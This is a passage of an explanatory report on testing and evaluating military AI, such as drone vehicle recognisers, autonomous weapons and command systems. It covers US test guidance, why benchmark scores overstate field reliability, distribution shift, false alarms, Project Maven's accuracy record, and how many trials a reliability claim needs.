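# Testing and certifying military AI: from laboratory results to reliability in operations

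## How militaries test equipment and what AI changes

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the work armed forces do to learn how equipment behaves before they depend on it. It ranges from bench tests of a single part to field exercises with whole units. Officials use the results to decide whether to buy a system, send it back to its makers or put it into service. The methods were developed for aircraft, missiles and vehicles. The US Air Force, for example, set up its test centre in 1951, partly because it was losing too many aircraft to accidents.

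Militaries now put artificial intelligence through the same testing process as other equipment. These systems include software that picks out objects in drone footage, weapons that find their own targets, and assistants that help headquarters staff plan. The US Defense Department had 378 recorded uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

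A hypothetical example makes the vocabulary easier to remember. An army wants a small, unarmed drone that films a road and marks any military vehicles on an operator's screen. The drone recognises vehicles using a neural network that the contractor trained on labelled aerial photographs.

Testing this drone might mean flying it over forty parked army trucks at noon and recording that it marked thirty-four. The test only produces data about behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation means comparing that result with a criterion (say, that the drone must find nine trucks in ten) and concluding that it falls short. Verification checks whether the drone meets its specification, such as a contract requirement to recognise trucks from 300 metres in daylight. Validation checks whether it meets users' needs in the place where they will use it. A drone can easily pass verification and fail validation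 if the contract specifies the wrong conditions, for example open roads and clear weather when the brigade is going to a forest in winter.

Certification is a formal statement by a named authority that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use. An aviation authority might certify that the drone is safe to fly below a certain height, but that certificate would not cover how well it finds trucks. Even if the drone has a full set of certificates, the military still has to make a fielding decision, weighing the test evidence against need, cost and time to decide whether to use it. An army with no other way to watch the road may reasonably field a drone that finds only 85 per cent of the trucks, provided its soldiers know that figure.

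### From component test to fielding

Testing starts with a model and a large collection of images, before there is a drone to fly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), written for operational testing of AI, divides the images into four sets. Developers fit the model to the training set and use a validation set to tune its settings ("validation" here is unrelated to validating the drone). Developers and testers share a test set, which they use to measure the finished model. Testers withhold a fourth, independent test set from the developers so that nobody can tune the model to it. This set shares no images with the others and includes unfamiliar conditions.

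The manual's basic measures are accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain an army truck, and the model flags 110 images, 90 of them correctly. Recall, the share of real trucks it found, is 90 per cent. Precision, the share of its flags that were right, is 90 out of 110, or about 82 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all images it sorted correctly, is 97 per cent. The accuracy figure makes the model look better than it is, because a model that never flagged anything would still score 90 per cent.

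Developmental testing puts the model into the machine to find faults and check the system against its specification. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit the drone's small processor, which can change how the model behaves, and the camera now shakes. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), contractors and government testers both carry out developmental tests, and the acquisition programme, the office that manages the purchase, often has its own test officials. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sets policy for developmental testing and checks whether there is enough of it.

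In operational testing, ordinary soldiers fly the drone under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, and the testers check whether the platoon finds the convoy. A drone with excellent recall can still fail if its false alarms lead the operator to ignore the screen. Under the manual, testers therefore also examine whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it misbehaves. The services run these tests through their own organisations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. Live-fire testing covers how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, and for AI the manual extends it to attacks on the data and the model.

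The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, also the name of the office) oversees the services' testing independently. By law, DOT&E must approve the operational test plans of major defence programmes, but it may never review a cheap drone. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list had 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 a year earlier, in a period of deep staff cuts.

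Aircraft have traditionally gone through these stages in strict order. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study chapter on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the process. A system that fails developmental testing returns to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. A system that passes both is cleared for fielding, and the service later declares an "initial operating capability" once an ordinary unit can use it effectively. An official called the milestone decision authority, rather than the testers, decides whether a programme moves forward. The soldiers should receive the drone together with its operating envelope, meaning the range of conditions and missions for which testers have shown its performance and someone has approved its use.

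### What machine learning changes

Machine learning, in which a model derives its behaviour from examples, is the kind of AI that disrupts this sequence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI programs that follow rules written by people as "just software", which testers can handle with standard methods.

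If a programmer had written the truck recogniser by hand, a tester could read the rules and look for missing cases. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of numerical parameters, and individual parameters generally have no plain meaning such as "wheel" or "gun barrel". The training data has also become part of the design. If the training photographs contained no snow, the drone may fail in snow even if the code has no mistakes, and a line-by-line review would not find the problem.

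Outputs also vary. A trained vision network will normally return the same answer for identical pixels, but a drone never films exactly the same pixels twice, and a tiny change in the input can flip the output. The department's testers call this brittleness, and because of it they cannot always reproduce a failure they have just seen. Two training runs on the same data can also yield different models. Language models add more variation because they usually choose each word partly by chance.

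Testers also need to know where to look for failures. An aircraft's performance changes smoothly over most of its flight envelope, and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as speeds near that of sound. Similarly, for radios, research on people shows that conversation deteriorates sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, according to the guidebook, no theory predicts where the equivalent thresholds lie, and poor performance can occur in patches throughout the range of conditions.

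Testers normally save effort by measuring at a few well-chosen points and interpolating between them, a method that statisticians call design of experiments. If the drone finds 95 per cent of trucks from 100 metres and 91 per cent from 200, they would expect it to find about 93 per cent from 150. With a learned model, that estimate may be wrong, because the model might do badly at 150 metres under a low sun and the results at the other two distances would not reveal it. The guidebook therefore treats average and worst-case performance as separate measurements, using ordinary experimental design for the average and a deliberate search for failures to find the worst case.

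Finally, models change often, because developers retrain them when conditions change, such as when an enemy repaints its trucks or the season turns. The National Academies committee thought it certain that fielded models would meet conditions absent from their training data, and concluded that retraining and retesting had to continue throughout a system's life. By contrast, GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major US weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. One long test near the end of development suits a system that changes little afterwards. But the army could soon be flying the drone with a retrained model that no tester has examined, because the test report covers only the earlier version.

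### Three kinds of system

How much each of these problems matters depends on what the AI does. The drone's recogniser is a perception model, which turns sensor data into labels. Perception models are the easiest kind to test because people can check the labels against the truth. They also have the most developed test procedures, since the 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers.

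An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If the drone carries a warhead and dives at whatever it recognises as a tank, the same perception model becomes part of an autonomous weapon. The model's score on the test images stays the same, but a false alarm that used to waste an operator's time can now kill someone. Testers therefore have to examine the whole chain from sensing to firing, including whether a person can stop it. The guidebook distinguishes autonomy, the delegation of a task to a machine, from AI, which is one means of carrying out that task. Ship-defence guns, for example, have used hand-written rules to engage incoming missiles for decades.

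Command systems help commanders and staffs understand a situation, plan, choose targets or direct forces, and some now rely on language models. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven during Operation Epic Fury. Some of these systems are becoming agentic, meaning the AI pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, tools and sources of information.

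Tests of AI that recommends military plans have no answer key, unlike tests of whether a photograph contains a tank, because competent officers can disagree about a plan. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) argues that no simple accuracy score can measure how well a system adheres to the legal duty of proportionality, which requires commanders to weigh expected military advantage against incidental harm to civilians. Callahan proposes that testers pose simulated tactical problems and judge the options a system recommends, for instance whether it offers a smaller munition when the target is next to a school. He works for Scale AI, a company that builds such benchmarks, so he has a stake in this solution, but the problem he describes is real.

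### Two diagnoses and the guidance that followed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress created, judged traditional military testing inefficient at providing assurance that AI would perform as intended alongside people and other systems. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its March 2021 final report, says that leaders will not adopt systems, and operators will not use them, if those systems routinely fail or behave unpredictably. The commissioners wanted testing to be continuous, from the writing of requirements through to monitoring in operation.

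Two years later, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, agreed and described the mismatch more specifically in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The line between developmental and operational testing blurs when a model keeps changing after it enters service, and testers struggle to identify which requirements to test against. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and was improvising project by project. It still held that the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as they do to aircraft. The Air Force had fielded little AI by then, mostly for vision and language processing, so the committee was judging the institution's readiness more than documenting systems that had failed.

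In 2023 the committee also pointed out that DOT&E had published no formal department-wide guidance on testing AI. DOT&E issued such guidance in December 2024, in the manual on operational testing, and the developmental testing guidebook followed in February 2025. The Department of Defense added a companion volume on autonomous systems, dated September 2025.

The February 2025 guidebook is for government test teams. It first covers what developmental testers produce and how AI affects it, then methods for machine learning (datasets, metrics, simulation, mathematical proof techniques and tools for looking inside models). It ends with how testers work with the people who write contracts, set requirements and issue certifications. It groups the purposes of developmental testing into four categories: characterising performance, characterising risk, informing engineering and informing the management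 of the purchase. Its most practical advice is to bring testers in early, while the developers are still choosing data and the army is deciding how it will use the system.

These documents have two limits. First, the manual assigns duties, but GAO notes that guidebooks are generally optional. In December 2025, GAO found that the binding policies for the programmes that take most of the weapons budget still largely omitted early involvement of testers and repeated rounds of testing. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, officials planned to revise those policies by the end of the year. Second, the 2024 manual expressly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and the guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves fuller treatment to later editions. Command systems like Maven were therefore used in combat before the procedures for testing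 them were ready.

### The Pentagon's AI office and its counterparts abroad

The 2024 manual makes the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) responsible for issuing guidance and best practices for testing AI and for helping to develop common tools. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary of Defense placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The Under Secretary, who oversees developmental testing, thus also took charge of the office meant to speed up the adoption of AI.

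On 13 November 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, renamed the CDAO's organisation the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows President Trump's September order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent explains in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that the new name marks no technical milestone and leaves existing AI regulations unchanged. Maven remains under the office, but later in November Pentagon spokespersons declined to tell Vincent who was running the programme.

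In Britain, the Ministry of Defence relies on its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory for research into testing AI, and on the company QinetiQ to run many of its trial ranges. NATO has a network of test centres attached to DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. Callahan notes that NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 aims to bring AI systems under a verifiable framework of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

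## Why a good benchmark score does not show that a system will work in the field

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers and an agreed method of scoring. Suppose the model in the truck-spotting drone finds 95 per cent of the trucks in a benchmark, and the contractor offers that figure to the brigade as proof that the drone will work. The argument needs four premises:

1. The model scored well on the test set.
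2. The test set represents what the drone will meet in operations.
3. The metric measures what the mission needs.
4. The brigade will fly the same system that the testers examined.

The benchmark supports only the first premise, and the score can be misleading even for that one. The other premises are claims about the operation and need separate evidence.

### How a model can score well without recognising vehicles

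If a contractor films forty trucks in one afternoon and splits the frames at random between the training and test sets, the test set will contain near-copies of the training images. The model can then score well because it has memorised details of that afternoon's footage.

Tuning has a similar effect. If a developer tries fifty versions of the model on the same 400 trucks, and every version would find 90 per cent of trucks in the long run, chance alone will scatter the scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The best of the fifty will probably score about 93 per cent, though the gain is smaller if the versions tend to miss the same trucks. The developer reports the best version's score in good faith, but on fresh images that version will find 90 per cent of trucks.

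The four datasets in the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing guard against both problems.

| Dataset | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Real images, synthetic images or both | Fitting the model; the manual rules out using it to evaluate operational performance |
| Validation | Images from the same population as the training set | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings |
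| Test | Images that may also come from that population | Measuring the finished model, with developers and testers using the same images |
| Independent test | Images built around existing military scenarios, covering familiar and unfamiliar conditions and allowing for faulty inputs | Measuring the model on data that its developers have never seen |

The training, validation and test sets may all come from the same photographs of the same roads, so they can all miss the same conditions. An independent set is supposed to reveal these gaps. If developers saw it, they could unintentionally tune the model to it just by collecting more images like the ones the model got wrong. Testers may therefore inspect the developers' data but withhold the independent set, which they are supposed to enlarge over time.

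Another problem is that models trained on the open internet may already have seen the test images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a search for systematic failures on military vehicle images using vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together. The researchers could rule out that the models had already trained on the images only for unpublished ones from a field campaign, not for the public ones.

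Withholding data will not catch every false success, though. Researchers have worked for decades on recognising vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images of the ground in any weather, day or night. Deep networks now score about 99 per cent on the standard benchmark, MSTAR. But MSTAR's vehicles stood in a single grass field. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a larger and more varied benchmark, argues that results from such ideal conditions cannot show that the problem is solved.

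The newer benchmark has a similar flaw. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (2026) tested a network on ATRNet-STAR images with the vehicle removed, leaving only the background. The network still named the right vehicle 63.3 per cent of the time, and the researchers checked that it was not identifying vehicles by the shape of the hole. Apparently it had learned which vehicles went with which patches of ground. When they tested on a different scene, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points, so the background cue was harmful there.

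The background-only test detects this, whereas a secret test set photographed in the same field would have missed it. Any contractor with labelled images could run a background-only test in an afternoon.

### Distribution shift

The second premise fails when there is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. A benchmark score is an average over the conditions in the test set. Suppose the drone's model detects 95 per cent of trucks in clear weather and 30 per cent in snow. If nine in ten trucks in the test set are in clear weather and the rest are in snow, the model scores 88.5 per cent. In a winter when four in five trucks are in snow, it detects only 43 per cent.

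If the testers report the two rates separately, the brigade can calculate the winter figure itself. This takes little effort, but it works only for conditions in the test set. If the set has no snow, the brigade can't calculate the missing rate, and someone has to photograph trucks in snow to measure it.

Bad weather is an obvious gap in benchmarks because it is hard to film. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on detecting drones with cameras, compares existing image collections by their coverage of seasons, rain, snow and fog. It notes that collecting and labelling real images in all these conditions is costly and hard to control.

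A vehicle detector trained in one region can do badly in another, even in good weather. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) list differences in road networks, urban layouts, vehicle types and image resolution as some of the reasons. They generated artificial images to narrow the gap, and improved average precision (a score that combines precision and recall) by 4 to 23 per cent over detectors trained only on the original region. An army can use this method if it knows in advance where it will operate.

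Changing the sensor or its viewing angle can matter as much as changing the country. In the SAR experiments, the researchers trained networks on 14 different sets of angles while holding the amount of data constant. Accuracy on a new angle depended on the gap to the nearest training angle, and the number of training angles made no difference. A tester defining an operating envelope therefore has grounds to approve angles close to those in the training data and to withhold approval for angles in a wide gap between them, however many training angles the contractor lists.

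Camouflage can make a vehicle hard to identify even when it is easy to see. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) reports tests on military vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage, which also hides a vehicle from sensors outside the visible range. The vehicles mostly stayed visible, but similar types were hard to tell apart. The pictures were close-ups from ground level, so they are weak evidence of whether a drone high above a wood would notice a netted howitzer. An enemy can also choose camouflage to exploit a known weakness, so the problem is more than a gap in the data.

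The angle results suggest that performance falls as operating conditions move away from the training data, and testers have to measure how fast. A paper from the Modern War Institute (2026) states a stricter rule, that machine learning is reliable only where operating conditions match training conditions. Taken literally, this would forbid almost any use, because the two never match exactly.

The 2024 manual suggests that testers measure how much the test set differs from the training set and how closely it resembles the operational environment. It also tells them to make sure that someone can detect drifting data promptly once the system is in use. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates software for this task by whether it detects a shift and how long it takes. An alarm is of little use to the platoon if the system has already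 been misreading snow for a week. The National Academies committee added that platforms must save the images their sensors captured when a model went wrong, because developers need them to retrain it.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Even when the test images look exactly like the battlefield, the score can mislead if targets are much rarer in the field than in the test set. A detector might have 95 per cent sensitivity (also called recall), meaning that it flags 95 per cent of real targets, and 95 per cent specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 95 per cent of everything else. Developers often test on balanced sets, in which half the objects are targets. In the field, perhaps one object in 1,000 is a target.

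| | Balanced test set | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Objects examined | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Real targets | 50,000 | 100 |
| True detections | 47,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 95% | about 2% |

The detector behaves identically in both columns. In the field there are simply far more harmless objects for it to get wrong. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, the general formula is:

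precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Raising precision to 90 per cent in this example, with sensitivity unchanged, would require a specificity of about 99.99 per cent, or one false alarm for roughly every 9,500 harmless objects. The detector currently raises one for every 20. If a second detector of the same quality checked every flag and made its mistakes independently, precision would rise only to about 27 per cent. Two detectors trained on similar images would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

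Whether it is acceptable for only about 2 per cent of flagged objects to be real targets depends on how the flags are used. The detector helps an analyst by cutting 100,000 objects to 5,090 while keeping nearly all the targets, although checking each flag for ten seconds would still take 14 hours. A weapon that attacked everything it flagged would hit about 53 wrong objects for every right one. The solution is for testers to estimate how rare targets will be, test on a realistic mixture of objects and report false alarms per hour or per square kilometre, which a commander can compare with the staff available.

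False alarms are a severe problem in searches from space. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told The Cipher Brief that the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 per cent of the field of view. That figure describes the objects' size rather than how often they appear, but it gives an idea of how much background can set off a false alarm.

A metric can also be too coarse for the mission. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) groups cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class to evaluate models trained on civilian pictures. The grouping was sensible for that purpose, but a perfect score on it would not show that a model can tell a tank from a bus. Shelby Pierson, formerly NGA's director for analysis, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that knowing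 something is a tank is often enough for intelligence analysis, whereas a targeting decision may depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

Some published measures of progress leave out accuracy. Whitworth's headline figure was an 80 per cent improvement in latency, the time the models take to produce detections. In Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, an Army general reports that passing a target from detection to a firing unit took 743 minutes in a 2020 experiment and later took less than one minute. Speed matters in war, but if a system becomes faster and its error rate stays the same, it also produces false alarms faster.

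### When confidence scores are wrong

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, and an operator could ignore any answer scored below 90 per cent. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. Testers check calibration by grouping the answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were correct.

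Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a calibration failure in an experimental target-recognition program. The program had been trained to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at an angle. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but 90 per cent confident. Simpson blamed the training data.

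This is weak evidence. It comes from one officer's spoken summary, which gave no sample size, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell which change caused the collapse. Still, the pattern is consistent with how classifiers work. A typical classifier divides 100 per cent probability among the categories it knows, so it has to assign an unfamiliar object to one of them. A high score for "missile" may only mean that the object resembles a missile more than it resembles the other options.

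Rare targets can make confidence scores inaccurate even when the sensor stays the same. On the balanced test set above, 95 per cent of flags are correct, so a developer could fairly label each one "95 per cent confident". In the field, only 2 per cent of flags with that label would be correct. Testers therefore have to measure calibration separately for each important condition, with a realistic share of targets. Soldiers also need instructions on how to use confidence scores, and Pierson finds little military doctrine on this.

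### The system that reaches the unit

The last premise, that the brigade will fly the same system the testers examined, can be false even if the model is unchanged. Detectors usually have a threshold, a confidence level below which they do not report a detection. If an operator lowers it to catch more trucks, false alarms rise too, and the sensitivity and specificity measured in testing no longer apply. A smaller processor or a cheaper camera can also change the results.

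Reusing a model on different equipment is a bigger step. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an attempt to adapt Project Maven algorithms, which had searched satellite images for objects such as tanks, to run on drones and recognise Chinese ships. The results were disappointing, partly because fitting the software to many kinds of drone was very difficult.

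To support this premise, a test report has to identify the exact model version, processor, sensor and threshold. Testers can then run a sample of the original test images through a delivered drone and check that its outputs match the original results. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. The premise comes into question again after each retraining.

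### What Project Maven's figures show

Project Maven, from which the Maven Smart System grew, began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. A week into the first combat trials in the Middle East, the project's algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

The algorithms performed worse in new environments. Manson, who has written a book about the project, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. After the invasion began, US forces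 gathered satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv, and the vendors retrained their models. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent, then began to recover.

The most widely quoted comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, and Maven's rate dropped below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. That drop agrees with Manson's account of snow. The figures are hard to use for much else without knowing how accuracy was defined, the share of real targets, and whether people and software saw the same images. Manson reports that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline.

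The comparison may also be unfair to the software. An analyst who has time for only a twentieth of the imagery, and finds 84 per cent of the tanks in it, finds about 4 per cent of all the tanks, assuming they are evenly spread. Software that processes all the imagery and finds 60 per cent of the tanks does far better, provided that people can cope with its false alarms.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has tried to keep its own evidence up to date. In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, Brigadier General John Cogbill explains that every 90 days its staff watch analysts confirm or reject the objects Maven has labelled as tanks, and compare the results with a baseline from 2020. In 2024 he gave the system a "C". This procedure measures precision on the corps's own data, which most benchmarks cannot do. But checking only the objects Maven flags does not reveal the tanks it missed.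 To find those, someone has to search a sample of the images in which Maven found nothing.

More recent results are mixed. Developers have trained models on a large collection of images of Chinese vessels, and in 2025 they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still well short of what the military wants, and that a drop of spray on a drone boat's only lens can interrupt tracking. According to ExecutiveGov, a divisional commander at the Army's Ivy Sting 2 exercise said that target recognition performed well on single targets and that multiple targets would be left to future tests. In a March 2026 Military Times article, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

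Evaluation has become more formal. NGA now has established criteria for judging models and a standard "model card", a short document that records a model's abilities and limits. MeriTalk reports that the agency has accredited two models, one of them from Maven.

Pierson draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same decade. She argues that computer vision is mature and that American agencies endanger themselves by adopting it so slowly. Her case is strongest for the two uses she puts first, spotting changes across wide areas and keeping track of known objects, where a person checks what the software finds. For targeting, she asks for much more, including examples of things that are not targets and validation across sensors, conditions and time. She adds that foundation models, which developers pretrain on very large and varied datasets, already generalise across sensors and environments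 with fewer hand-made labels. However, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* cites recent benchmarks in which the robustness of even foundation models built for overhead imagery varied with the kind of distribution shift.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful. Running a model over 10,000 stored images costs very little, and anyone can repeat the test and get the same result. Two contractors can also take the same test, which is almost impossible on a live range, where the light changes between flights. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the radar field, finds that recent methods have nearly saturated the classic benchmarks, but still treats them as useful for standardised comparison. Saturation limits that use, because a benchmark can no longer rank entrants once every serious one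 scores 99 per cent.

Benchmarks are also more useful for rejecting systems than for approving them. Suppose half of all candidate models are good enough for a mission, and 95 per cent of the good ones pass a benchmark, along with 60 per cent of the bad ones. A pass raises the chance that a model is good enough from 50 per cent to only 61 per cent, while a fail lowers it to 11 per cent. If a model cannot find trucks on an open road at noon, the army does not need to pay for a test flight over a forest in winter.

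Benchmarks are also valuable for diagnosis. Researchers used stored images to expose the background shortcut and to measure the effect of viewing angle. The viewing-angle study used 14 sets of training angles and three repetitions, and no air force would fly that many sorties to answer one question about one model.

A poor score should count against a system only for conditions like those in the test. Matviyuk, whose automatic targeting misses most camouflaged vehicles, still considers it effective in large offensives where the targets are in the open.

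## How many tests and which scenarios are enough

Suppose the brigade's drone finds all forty trucks on its next test flight. Before relying on that result, the brigade needs to calculate how high a reliability forty successes can support. It also needs to know which conditions the test covered, because finding trucks on an open road at noon is no evidence that the drone can find them in a forest at dusk, even after thousands of flights. Testers also need to repeat flights in each condition, because one flight in each of a thousand conditions gives no reliability figure for any of them.

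### How many trials support a reliability figure

In each trial, the drone either finds a truck or misses it. If the trials are independent and the drone's true chance of finding the truck is *R*, its chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. If *R* is 99 per cent, the drone would find forty trucks in a row 67 per cent of the time, and a somewhat less reliable drone would often do so too. A perfect score in forty trials therefore does not rule out a drone that falls short of 99 per cent.

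To rule it out, testers choose *n* so large that a drone at the limit would rarely pass. If they want confidence *C*, the chance of passing must be no more than 1 − *C*:

*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of failure-free trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

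| Reliability to be shown | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Forty successes in forty trials support a reliability of only about 93 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That confidence level means that a drone below the required reliability would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a drone that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being reliable enough, because that chance also depends on how reliable the drone was likely to be before the test.

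Zero-failure tests need the fewest trials, but they reject many good systems. A drone with a true reliability of 99.5 per cent, better than the army asked for, would get through 299 trials without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) describes the same trade-off for medical implants, where plans that allow some failures need more units but give a sound product a better chance of passing. If the army allows one miss, it needs 473 trials instead of 299, but a drone that is 99.9 per cent reliable will pass 92 per cent of the time instead of 74 per cent. Testers have to choose the plan before they start, because the 5 per cent limit no longer holds if they extend a failed test until the figures improve.

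A contractor can pass a test that counts only missed trucks by lowering the detection threshold until the drone flags almost everything. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) allows for the possibility that developers have tuned their systems to pass. One remedy is to make developers state the threshold before the test, though the army then needs a rule for what happens if the system fails. Testers can also set a separate limit on false alarms.

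### What the formula assumes

The formula treats trials as independent. Suppose the army tests a system on 300 trucks over 30 flights, ten per flight, and it finds them all. If light and haze decide the outcome, the system will tend to find or miss all ten trucks on a flight together. In the extreme case, the army has only 30 independent trials and has shown a reliability of about 90 per cent instead of 99. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence an approximation at best when a system makes one decision after another. Counting flights or whole missions is therefore safer than counting video frames.

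It also assumes a fixed system with a constant chance of failure. If the contractor retrains the model after trial 200, the count starts again, unless someone can justify carrying the earlier results over.

Finally, the trials have to be a representative sample of operations. Software engineers call the expected mix of conditions the operational profile. If a fifth of the brigade's flights will be at dusk, about a fifth of the trials in a simple random sample should be too. Planners have to guess the profile for a war that has not started, and their guess is often the weakest part of the calculation.

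Testers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. A log that lists four errors in 50,000 decisions without separating false alarms from misses omits a distinction that matters for both safety and statistics. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse records can lead assessors to make dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to be cautious.

### Rare and catastrophic failures

An army might accept a drone that fails to spot one truck in ten. If it arms the drone, it will want the drone to attack friendly vehicles far less often, perhaps in no more than one in 100,000 engagements. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take 299,572 engagements without such an error. At twenty a day, the trials would last 41 years, and the model would be obsolete long before they ended.

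Researchers have studied this problem in self-driving cars. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes deaths no more often than human drivers do, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cuts this to 69 million in one example by using Bayesian inference, which combines test results with evidence that assessors already have. The saving depends on that earlier evidence being sound, and it disappears if the car performs badly. In an example with 43 deaths, the Bayesian method required 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements so strict that failure-free operation alone could never feasibly show they are met.

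Military testers can borrow the Bayesian approach. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a summary of research for DOT&E, describes methods for pooling results from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests. Pooling can substantially reduce the number of trials, but not by the factor of a thousand or more that the armed drone would need. The rest of the case has to come from design measures that limit the harm, such as a restricted area of operation, and from simulated trials to the extent that they count as evidence.

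### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose the testers list ten factors that could affect the drone: vehicle type, camouflage, ground cover, weather, light, season, height, camera angle, flying speed and nearby traffic. If each has four settings, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which is too many to fly even once each.

Combinatorial testing replaces the full set of tests with a much smaller one in which every combination of a few settings appears at least once. To cover every pair, testers would include at least one flight with snow and netting, one with snow and dusk, and so on. Ten factors with four settings each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair can be set in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, which gives 720 pairs of settings. Each flight fixes all ten factors and so covers 45 of the 720, which means at least 16 flights are necessary.

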